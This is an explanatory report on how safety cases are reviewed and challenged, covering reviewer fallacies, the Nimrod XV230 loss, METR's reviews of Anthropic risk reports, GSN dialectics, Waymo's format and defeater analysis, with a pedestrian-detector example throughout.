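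*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) explains that safety arguments are mostly inductive, which means that the evidence makes the conclusion probable but does not prove it. An imaginative reviewer can always find some way for the conclusion to be false, so the reviewer has to judge which possibilities are likely enough to matter.

The last stage is to test the evidence. The collection plan shows which images the developers meant to collect, not which ones they have. The test report may describe an older version of the network, or the developers may have used the same test to choose between versions. The empty issue log is weak evidence unless somebody looked for issues. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues call relying on an absence of reported issues "arguing from ignorance" in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. It is not a fallacy if the developers can show that a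 sufficiently exhaustive search found nothing.

A reviewer can reject an argument and still accept its conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did so when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, because the model couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability respondents could choose for the model becoming such a replacement within three months was "<50%", so even a unanimous answer would have been compatible with a 40% chance.

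METR also objected to inferring that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Such a model might still speed up that research dramatically, which could also be dangerous. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use, and would probably have disagreed without it.

### How many flaws reviewers find

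Greenwell and colleagues wanted to know whether fallacies are common in real safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each one independently, noted any faulty reasoning, and then agreed on which of their objections were right.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
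|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe (9 pages) | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay (22 pages) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European air traffic as one system (2 pages) | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

(Reviewer A originally flagged three fallacies in the waste case, but the reviewers later decided that one was valid reasoning.)

A compliance check would miss many of the fallacies. In the first safety case, four statements supported a claim that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of them established only that somebody had specified parts of the training. In the air traffic case, the argument went region by region and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Both reviewers noticed this.

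The two reviewers agreed on much less than the totals suggest. Sixteen of the 29 fallacies in the first case were irrelevant reasons, and nearly all of these repeated one inference, which reviewer A stopped marking after the first few instances. Of the other 13, reviewer A found ten and reviewer B found three, with none in common. Each objected twice to ambiguous language, but in different passages.

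The overlap gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. In the air traffic case, B found 4 of A's 10 fallacies, or 40%. If B was equally good at finding the others, B's 8 fallacies were also 40% of the total:

**total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (10 × 8) ÷ 4 = 20**

Together the two reviewers found 14 fallacies, which leaves about six undetected. A third reviewer as good as B would find two or three of these. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to find the fallacies that are easiest to spot. Reviewers with similar training may also share blind spots, as detection channels trained on similar images do.

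This is a very small study. The reviewers were testing their own hypothesis that fallacies are prevalent, and at least two of the safety cases were preliminary. They judged only the reasoning, so the results don't show that any of the systems were unsafe. Still, two people with at least a basic knowledge of fallacies read the same few pages and produced mostly different lists, which is a good reason not to rely on one reviewer.

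To help reviewers, Greenwell and colleagues combined five general lists of fallacies into a single list of 33, grouped by the type of argument in which they occur. Someone reading a statistical argument, for instance, can look for unrepresentative samples and false precision without learning the whole list. They planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would try to identify fallacious arguments, with some participants using the list and others working without it. Such a trial could also measure false alarms, which matter because developers who receive 50 bad objections may overlook a good one.

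Such trials are particularly worthwhile because reviewing safety arguments is manual work that requires expensive expertise, as Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) note in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Software could probably detect a circular argument, but it would need a lot of information about streets to detect that an argument had overlooked umbrellas.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

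On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In an independent review published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that the safety case was the best opportunity to catch serious design flaws that had lain dormant for years.

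One of the flaws was that leaking fuel could reach a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open" and 30% "unclassified", and this fire hazard was among them. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems didn't disclose these figures to the ministry when it handed over the work. The project team then assessed the remaining risks on an inadequate basis. QinetiQ hadn't read BAE Systems' reports and sent somebody poorly briefed to the handover meeting, but it later signed off the work.

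One reason is that few of those involved expected to find any problems. Bruxelles2 (2009) quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that they widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. They treated the aircraft's good record as a reason not to look for problems, even after a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

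QinetiQ was a separate company, which would satisfy the strictest grade of independence in IEC 61508, but it missed the gaps in the documents because it didn't read them. The case is good evidence that an independent party's signature doesn't establish that a review took place. It gives little reason to doubt careful review, since anyone who had opened the reports and counted the open hazards would have known that the work was unfinished.

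The case also shows a limit of the fallacy list, which excludes malicious fallacies because Greenwell and colleagues assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception. Reviewers who make the same assumption may not ask what a developer has chosen to leave out.

In a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent military airworthiness authority. The review also proposed making safety cases shorter and easier to understand, which should make it harder for a reviewer to justify not reading them. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists "succinct" and "document-lite" among its principles.

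### What reviewers need

A reviewer of conventional software can learn a lot from the requirements, code and test results. To review a pedestrian detector, they also need the images, the labels, the trained network and a record of the versions the developers tested and rejected. Ideally, the reviewer would also have a test set the developers have never seen.

METR's August 2026 review of Anthropic's next risk report shows how much access can matter. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The public report put the speed-up below a factor of two. A private version said it could plausibly be above two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR saw both versions and internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from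 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have found the discrepancy by reading only the public version. But outsiders can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

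Reviewers need expertise to make good use of access. Few people understand both safety arguments and neural networks, and AI companies compete to hire many of them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

Even experts lack established methods for reviewing safety arguments about the most advanced AI models. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussions about auditing AI companies are premature, because the companies don't make structured claims about risk that somebody could clearly verify or refute. On this view, a reviewer's first job is to get the developer to write down an argument. Reviewers of pedestrian detectors can at least ask for a miss rate and measure it.

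Reviews also take time, and a learned system may change before a review ends. METR began its official review of the Opus 4.6 report on 6 March 2026 and sent its final versions to Anthropic on 27 April, over seven weeks later. If a carmaker released a new detector every three weeks, a review that long would finish two versions late. The developer and reviewer could agree beforehand on which changes require a new review, so that the developer doesn't decide alone whether the old approval still applies. New training data would require one, at least for the claims that depend on that data, but a change to the car's menus wouldn't.

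A reviewer has an incentive to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them, because the developer can choose a more lenient reviewer next time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR doesn't accept payment for its reviews, though companies give it access to their models. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts consider a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning reviewers, or by paying them from fees collected from all developers.

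Finally, somebody has to be able to act on a bad review. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it didn't. Under the terms it announced in October 2026, it can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions. METR can therefore embarrass a developer but can't stop a release. An aviation authority can refuse a certificate, though it may delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer, as happened with the 737 MAX. Where carmakers certify their own vehicles, as in the United States, a reviewer hired by the company can only decline to sign. The company should therefore decide in advance who can overrule that refusal, and should not give that power to the person responsible for the release date.

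## Dialectics: writing the counter-arguments into the safety case

An engineer who has to show that a pedestrian detector is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Every result in the safety case can be accurate and the argument still one-sided, because nobody looked hard for images on which the detector fails. An outside reviewer may notice, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, point out that such reviewers are typically involved only occasionally, mostly towards the end. By then, changing the design is expensive. Dialectics starts earlier, with people developing arguments against a claim alongside those for it, recording both, and resolving the conflict openly.

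### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated part of it in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two and proposed triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fitted both their guess and the actual rule, that the numbers had to increase. Trying a triple that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 3, would have shown them it was wrong. Developers make a similar mistake when they test a detector only on the kinds of pedestrian they expect it to find.

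Guidance from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists several related biases. People scrutinise unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, and an author who has spent years on a safety case may dismiss a rise in failures in service because it contradicts the calculations in the case.

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) examines how certifiers decide whether a product reduces the risk of specific losses to an acceptable level. In a passage that the SCSC group quotes, she argues that certification should focus on trying to show that the system is unsafe, to avoid confirmation bias. The bias could also spread from the developer to the regulator. Andrew Rae summarised her view on a system-safety mailing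 list, writing that a regulator who reads a case for safety may adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it instead of acting as their adversary.

Some official definitions seem to encourage this. Britain's Military Aviation Authority defines a safety case as an argument that an air system is safe, so an author who concludes that it isn't safe hasn't, by that definition, written one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a description of the risks and the measures that reduce them, which leaves the conclusion open. The SCSC group prefers the second approach. It holds that a well-evidenced case showing that a system is not yet safe is successful, because decision-makers badly need to know that.

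### Replies to Leveson

Defenders of safety cases doubt that the bias is unique to safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on the same mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why it wouldn't equally affect the engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf in civil aviation, where compliance with standards matters more. According to a message in the thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and assessors approach the two the same way.

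This is a good reply to the claim that safety cases create the bias, but if the bias affects both kinds of assessment, both need a remedy.

The SCSC group objects that people who look only for danger will be biased too. A team told to prove that a car is unsafe will always find something, and could block a car that is safer than the human drivers it would replace. The group therefore suggests that a safety case argue both sides, or that a separate "unsafe case" accompany it.

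In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the belief that developers always write safety cases at the end of a project. All three work on safety cases themselves, but they regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible.

There is little evidence for the effect in safety work. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research as showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. The Nimrod safety case, whose authors assumed that the aircraft was safe, is a vivid but single example. Another message from the mailing list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), adds that a system may be acceptably safe even if the argument for it has many flaws. Finding biased arguments is therefore not enough to support Leveson's comparison. Researchers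 would have to find out whether regulators wrongly approve systems more often when they rely on safety cases than when they check prescribed measures.

### How GSN records a challenge

Version 3 of Goal Structuring Notation added symbols for dialectics in 2021. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) links the addition to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases after the loss of the Nimrod.

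A dashed arrow with an open head represents a challenge. It runs from a rectangle containing a counter-claim, or a circle referring to counter-evidence, to the target of the challenge. The target can be any element in the diagram, such as a claim, an assumption or an item of evidence, or an arrow between two elements. A cross over an element or arrow marks it as defeated.

According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard, counter-evidence defeats its target if it is valid and sufficient. A counter-claim, like any other claim, needs its own argument and evidence, and it only raises a doubt until it has them. Developers can answer by disputing the counter-claim, its evidence or the dashed arrow. If their answer succeeds, the cross moves from the target to the original challenge.

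The standard doesn't settle how to treat a challenge before it is resolved. In its worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, and the target recovers only if someone defeats the challenge. The standard also permits treating a new challenge as an open question. The first convention is safer for challenges that come with evidence, because developers can't leave them open and keep relying on the target, but applying it to every passing thought would make the diagram useless.

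People also have to decide how far a defeat spreads. Suppose a claim rests on three sub-claims, about the product, the development process and experience in service, and somebody defeats the third. The standard allows experts to judge that the claim still stands with weaker support, and advises them to record their reasons in the accompanying text. This is realistic, but it allows the bias that dialectics should remove. A developer who wants the top claim to survive can accept a challenge at the bottom of the diagram and decide that its effects stop one level up.

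### A dispute about recall

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti illustrate dialectics with a claim that a detector's recall meets its target. The counter-claim is that problems with the labels and the sampling undermine the tests. For the detector that found 39,800 of 40,000 pedestrians, the two sides might look like this:

- **Claim:** The detector finds at least 98% of pedestrians in its operating conditions.
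  - *Evidence:* a test report with a measured recall of 99.5%
- **First counter-claim:** Some of the labels are wrong.
  - *Evidence:* a check of 1,000 labels that found three errors
- **Second counter-claim:** The test images don't represent the street.
  - *Evidence:* recording logs that show very few rainy nights

The two counter-claims should point to different parts of the diagram. The first should point to the test report, because wrong labels make the report's count inaccurate. The second is about what follows from the count, even if the count is right, so its dashed arrow should point to the arrow between the report and the claim. The GSN standard warns that people easily attack sound evidence when their objection is to how it has been used. If the engineers aimed the second challenge at the report, the developers could appear to answer it by showing that they had counted correctly.

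The developers can probably defeat the first counter-claim, since discounting the result for label errors alone left the cautious estimate of recall just above 98%. Allowing for doubts about sampling lowered the estimate below the target, so the developers need a better answer to the second counter-claim. They have four options.

| Response | In the example | Effect on the rest of the argument |
|---|---|---|
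| Collect more data | Engineers record pedestrians on rainy nights and repeat the test. | The new result may defeat either the challenge or the claim. |
| Weaken the claim | The claim now covers only daylight and dry nights. | Claims higher up can no longer rely on the detector on rainy nights. |
| Change the system | The car refuses to drive on rainy nights. | The developers need evidence that it recognises rain in time. |
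| Accept the doubt | The company releases the car with the challenge unanswered. | Somebody has to explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. |

Collecting data is the only response that could show that the challengers were wrong. It could also expose a problem with the claim. If the detector finds 99.6% of pedestrians in most conditions but only 90% on rainy nights, and one encounter in ten happens on such a night, overall recall is 98.6%. That meets the claimed 98%, although the detector misses one pedestrian in ten on rainy nights. The challengers should then move their objection one level up in the argument and dispute whether 98% on average is enough to make the car safe.

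Weakening a claim takes the least effort and is the easiest response to abuse, because changing a few words removes the conflict from the diagram without changing the car. It is still the right response when the stronger claim was unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who are 90% confident that a system meets the third safety integrity level. With some further modelling and assumptions, they might become 99% confident that it does better than the second level, which may be enough for their decision.

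GSN lets developers keep accepted doubts in the final diagram. A regulator can then see the objection about rainy nights and ask who accepted it. If the developers delete the objection, the regulator has to think of it independently.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses a simpler format. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, 2023) presents claims in a table with arguments, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. A reply to a reply is harder to show in a table than in a GSN diagram, but readers don't need to learn a notation, and they can easily notice when the space for counter-arguments is empty.

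It helps to separate limitations from counter-arguments. An author can easily admit the limitation that "the test set contains few rainy nights", but must answer the counter-argument that "the detector will therefore miss people under umbrellas".

Waymo's paper explains how the company builds its safety case but doesn't include the full case. Waymo also publishes mileage and crash figures, so outsiders can test the case's conclusion to some extent by comparing them with figures for human drivers, at least for injuries that happen often enough to compare. But outsiders can't learn from these figures which counter-arguments Waymo's engineers raised about a particular software release, or whether they answered them well.

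### Counter-claims and counter-cases in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, brings counter-arguments in at the level of individual evidence. Evidence should do more than fit the claim. It should also be much less likely if the claim is false. One measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if *c* is false:

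**support = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))**

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, around zero for worthless evidence and negative for counter-evidence. Suppose the claim is that the detector works on rainy nights as well as in daylight. A detector that does so has a 95% chance of passing a test made up almost entirely of daylight images. One that fails in the rain might have a 90% chance of passing the same test, so the support is only 0.05 ÷ 1.85, or about 0.03. If a test on rainy nights reduces the failing detector's chance of passing to 5%, a pass gives support of 0.9.

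Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend estimating these probabilities as low, medium or high, and the question is useful even without numbers. In their example, an analyst offers "the system passed N tests" as evidence of reliability. The question is then whether an unreliable system could have done the same. It could, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't matter. The analyst therefore changes the statement to N successive demands without a failure, and no other failures.

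They also propose a counter-case, a complete assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. A separate team could write it, in the hope that people with a different viewpoint will raise unexpected objections. The developers have to answer every objection, because a single strong one is enough to establish that a system is unsafe, much as an attacker needs only one way into a computer network.

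But a team working in complete isolation may build an argument so different that its objections don't apply to the original. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from the developers' own case, attacking each claim and treating each problem the developers say they have solved as a possible counter-claim. That keeps the objections relevant, but it also ties the challengers to the developers' view of the system. If the original case never mentions umbrellas, a counter-case built this way won't either. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby still thought the usefulness of counter-cases had to be evaluated in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) kept a place for "negative perspectives", a record of the doubts people raised about a case and how they resolved them.

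What outsiders can check differs among the three approaches.

| Approach | What its authors have published | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| GSN dialectics | Rules and illustrative diagrams | Whether a diagram follows the rules |
| Waymo's safety case | The method, plus mileage and crash figures | The safety record, but not the internal disputes |
| Assurance 2.0 | The method, with partial examples | Whether the reasoning in the examples holds |

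### Who should argue against the system

Good authors have always challenged their own work. The SCSC group recommends that authors anticipate objections and admit where their evidence is weak, but it acknowledges that criticising one's own thinking is difficult in isolation.

The group recommends asking colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", which tends to attract answers from people who agree. Researchers at the University of York have gone further with a tool that treats a review as a dialogue. Reviewers can question part of an argument, challenge it, offer a counter-argument or demand that the author resolve a problem.

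The SCSC group also draws a comparison with a court, where the prosecution and the defence present separate cases. But a defence lawyer doesn't work for the prosecutor, while two teams in one company usually answer to the same managers, who want to release the product and often decide which side has won. The company should still use an internal challenger, who is better informed than most outsiders. It could make the arrangement credible by letting the challenger decide whether a reply resolves the objection, and by sending every remaining disagreement to the independent assessor.

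### Objections that are too easy to answer

A developer can also fill a safety case with weak objections and defeat them all. The SCSC group's own example shows how easily this could happen. In it, the author claims that engineers have identified all threats to a system, based on a structured brainstorm. Someone objects that structured brainstorms are not a good approach, and the author defeats the objection by replying that standards recommend them. Someone else produces a threat missing from the register, and the author defeats that objection by replying that the threat is unrealistic where the system will operate.

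Neither reply is convincing. The first relies on a standard, but a safety argument should examine whether that reliance is justified, and the people who wrote it may never have considered a system like this one. The second may be right about the missing threat, but the brainstorm's participants either missed that threat or rejected it without recording why, which is a reason to look for others. A stronger objection would be that the brainstorm missed at least one threat and nobody knows how many more.

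The example is meant to explain the notation, so its weakness isn't evidence of what real projects do. But it does show that a page full of crossed-out objections can look rigorous when it isn't. An assessor could ask who raised each objection and how many led to a change. If a developer recorded 60 challenges and none altered the system, its tests or even the wording of a claim, either the developer was exceptionally careful or the challenges were chosen because they were easy to answer.

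### The cost, and when to stop

Every reply can attract another objection, so a dispute has no natural end. Chinneck and Oakshott (2021) wrote *Six Honest Serving Men for Today* to raise the profile of dialectics among safety engineers. According to the SCSC group's guidance, their examples use a list of guidewords to direct the challenges, and the work is finished when someone has applied every guideword to every part of the argument.

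The title alludes to Kipling's verse about the questions what, why, when, how, where and who. If a safety case had 300 claims, warrants and items of evidence, and engineers asked all six questions about each one, they would have to answer 1,800 questions. At five minutes each, that would take 150 hours, not including time to investigate any problems. A large project could manage this, though it would do better to start with the claims whose failure could kill someone. Completing the list shows only that people asked every question on it. The SCSC group accepts that the stopping rule is valid only if the guidewords are complete.

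Writing counter-arguments also takes time away from other work. Leveson's wider complaint is about paperwork, and MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Adding counter-arguments could make this worse. Dialectics is worth the time if objections lead to new tests and design changes, which is another reason to count how many do.

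### Language models as challengers

Language models could make objections much easier to produce. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes using them to find weaknesses in assurance cases, and *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports practical experience of generating such objections. A model's objections don't depend on the developers' willingness to criticise their own argument, and engineers can run the model again whenever the argument changes. Its training data probably also includes far more accounts of accidents than any one engineer has read, so it might well produce objections that the engineers would miss.

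*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives language models a larger role. It examines an argument that an advanced AI model's abilities can't be misused for cyberattacks. It uses a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. In this version, language models replace all the experts and estimate how likely the argument's lowest-level claims are to be true. The paper reports that confidence is hard to quantify, but that trying to quantify it can improve the safety case. It also proposes a way to decide which objections developers should investigate first.

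Prioritizing objections matters because a model can produce more of them than people can read. If it generates 200, of which 20 deserve investigation, and an engineer needs ten minutes to assess each of the 200, sorting them takes about 33 hours, or 1 hour 40 minutes for each useful objection. That time is well spent if it reveals a fatal flaw, but not if it only turns up 20 ambiguous words.

A panel of language models is also less independent than it appears. Ten copies of one model have the same training, so agreement among them adds little evidence. The problem is worse if the developers used that model to write the safety case. Engineers could use models from different companies and also keep a human challenger.

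A model given only the text of a safety case can suggest that the images include too few rainy nights, but can't establish it. In GSN terms, it supplies a counter-claim without evidence. With access to the recording logs and test results, it could look for that evidence. Models have improved so much since 2024 that early results on this task are a poor guide to what they can do now.

### How to test dialectics

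In 2021 the SCSC group described the use of dialectics in assurance cases as relatively immature, with few public examples from real projects. It cited a study in which Chinneck and Oakshott examined two randomly chosen accidents involving new technology. They concluded that a dialectic approach could have revealed at least some of the weaknesses in time, including single points of failure and a failure to adapt to changed operating conditions. Random selection stopped them from picking convenient accidents, but they knew the outcome of both, and it is much easier to write the right objection after an accident. The study also doesn't show how many false alarms the method would raise about systems that never had an accident.

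Habli and colleagues list the lack of control studies among the obstacles to finding out whether safety cases work. They also argue against comparing safety cases with doing nothing, because the money would otherwise go to some other safety activity.

A fair trial of dialectics would follow the same principle. Researchers could plant 20 known flaws in a realistic safety case and give copies to several groups of engineers. Some groups would write counter-arguments, some would review the case in the ordinary way and some would use a language model, all for the same number of hours. The researchers would then count the planted flaws and false alarms each group reported. Another group should spend the same hours testing the detector, because a test such as filming in the rain at night might reveal more than any of the arguments.

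## Defeater analysis: searching for reasons an argument could fail

Defeater analysis is a methodical search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety argument might fail.

The idea comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose a wall looks red. If the person who painted it says it's white, that is a reason to believe it isn't red, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If a visitor notices a red lamp shining on the wall, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater. Verheij notes in *Arguments and Their Strength* that Pollock's concept of defeaters has become widespread, while his opposition to measuring argument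 strength with probabilities has had less influence.

Safety engineers often add undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence itself. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) uses all three types. Suppose the claim is that a detector finds at least 98% of pedestrians both by day and at night, and the evidence is a test report showing a recall of over 99% in each condition.

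| Type | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | On recent night drives, the detector missed 30 of 600 pedestrians. |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | All the night tests took place in dry weather, so a detector could pass them and still miss people in the rain. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The test program counted some successes twice. |

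If the rebutting defeater is true, the developers have to improve the detector or weaken the claim. If either of the others is true, the detector may still be good enough, but the developers need a better reason to think so.

Writers don't all use these words the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby call any inadequacy in the evidence for a claim "undercutting", including when the evidence comes from testing an earlier version of the system. The labels matter less than questioning the claim, the evidence and the inference separately.

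### Eliminative argumentation

In eliminative argumentation, engineers try to remove the reasons for doubting a safety claim, whereas most safety arguments consist of support for the claim. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed the idea in *Eliminative Induction* because engineers had no agreed way to explain how much confidence an assurance case deserves. They developed it into a full method in a 2015 report for the Software Engineering Institute.

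*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces the reasoning behind defeater analysis to Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that scientists should test a general rule in different circumstances instead of collecting cases that fit it. When Karl von Frisch investigated whether bees can tell colours apart, he put sugar on a blue card and watched whether they came back to it. The bees might have been following the smell or the shape instead, so he varied those too. Watching another thousand bees return to the same card would not have ruled out smell. Engineers would likewise learn almost nothing about rain from another million images of pedestrians on dry nights.

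An engineer can apply the method to the pedestrian detector in five steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that a fact could contradict it.
2. List the reasons why it might be false.
3. Find evidence against each of these reasons.
4. Look for reasons why that evidence might be wrong, or might not eliminate the doubt even if it is right.
5. Repeat the last two steps for each new doubt.

Goodenough and colleagues draw the result as a "confidence map". Part of one for the detector might look like this:

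- **Claim:** The detector finds at least 98% of pedestrians both by day and at night.
  - **Rebutting defeater:** Unless it misses more than 2% of them at night.
    - **Evidence:** In a night test, it found 4,960 of 5,000 pedestrians.
      - **Undermining defeater:** But the test program may have counted some successes twice.
        - **Evidence:** A second engineer recounted the results by hand and got the same total. *Assumed OK.*
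    - **Inference rule:** If it found over 98% in the test, it misses no more than 2% at night.
      - **Undercutting defeater:** Unless the test left out conditions in which it performs worse. *Unresolved.*

A GSN diagram can end with a reference to the test report, but a confidence map continues until the engineer marks each branch "OK" or "assumed OK". An inference rule is OK if it is true by definition and therefore has no undercutting defeaters. "Assumed OK" means that the engineer thinks raising another doubt would be unproductive. For example, the second engineer may have used the same faulty list of images, and a reviewer who thinks this likely can challenge the "assumed OK" mark.

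The main advantage over an ordinary safety argument is that the writer has to state the inference rule. An engineer who reads "if it found over 98% in the test, it misses no more than 2% at night" can easily think of exceptions, but is much less likely to question an unlabelled arrow from the test report to the claim.

### Why 9 of 10 is not 90%

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence in a claim as i|n, read "i of n", where n is the number of defeaters at the ends of the map's branches and i is the number the engineers have eliminated. If they have eliminated nine of ten, confidence is 9|10, which does not mean there is a 90% probability that the claim is true or that the system is safe.

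To see why this is wrong, suppose each of the nine eliminated defeaters still has a 2% chance of being true, because the evidence against it might be mistaken. Let r be the chance that the remaining one is true. If the ten are independent:

**P(none of the ten is true) = 0.98⁹ × (1 − r)**

| Remaining defeater | r | P(none of the ten is true) |
|---|---|---|
| A random memory error corrupted the test report without anyone noticing. | Almost 0 | 83% |
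| The detector performs much worse in rain. | 20% | 67% |
| The engineers tested the wrong version of the software. | 50% | 42% |

All three cases score 9|10, meaning that nine of the ten listed defeaters have been ruled out. None of the percentages is the probability that the detector is safe. They leave out defeaters that nobody listed, which makes them too high. But a true defeater may undermine the argument without making the detector unsafe. For example, if the engineers tested the wrong version by mistake, the version in the car could still be just as good.

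Graydon gives the memory error and the wrong version as examples of defeaters that obviously differ in importance, and points out that two honest analysts can divide the same doubt into different numbers of defeaters. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) themselves give an example where the same evidence produces 1|2 or 3|4, depending on how the analyst counts gaps in test coverage.

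Another of their examples shows how much the count of eliminated defeaters can differ from a probability. Engineers want 99% statistical confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs. They need 4,603 random tests without a failure, because a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of passing them all. The confidence map divides these tests into two defeaters, a possible failure in the first 4,100 and one in the other 503. After 4,100 successes, the engineers have eliminated only one of the two defeaters, but they already have more than 98% statistical confidence, because 0.999⁴¹⁰⁰ is about 0.017.

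The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalised Bacon's idea, used the original version of i|n only for ranking. Scientists in a field would agree on a list of tests, starting with the circumstances most likely to disprove a hypothesis, and each test would include the variations from all the earlier ones. For pedestrian detectors, the tests might vary darkness, then darkness and rain, then darkness, rain and umbrellas. A detector that passes all three has better support than one that fails when umbrellas appear, but the ranks don't show how much better. They also aren't comparable with ranks from a different list, such as one for brakes.

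Goodenough and colleagues drop the ordered list and count all defeaters equally. They recognise that defeaters vary in importance, but they expect developers to leave out trivial ones and advise readers to focus on the number of doubts that remain. This is better than focusing on the fraction, but one remaining doubt can still concern a memory error or the wrong software. Graydon found no published evidence that the benefits of such counts outweigh the harm from misreading them. A safety case should therefore state the remaining doubts and use the count as a record of progress.

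### When Assurance 2.0 treats a case as finished

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, uses a series of tests that a case must pass, rather than counting, to decide whether the case is finished. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out these tests.

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Valid | Every claim has support, and every branch ends in evidence, a justified assumption or an accepted risk. |
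| Sound | People judge that the evidence is strong enough and that each step really does establish the claim above it. |
| Indefeasibly sound | No credible new information would change that judgement. |
| Closed | The argument is complete, and no defeater is still active. |

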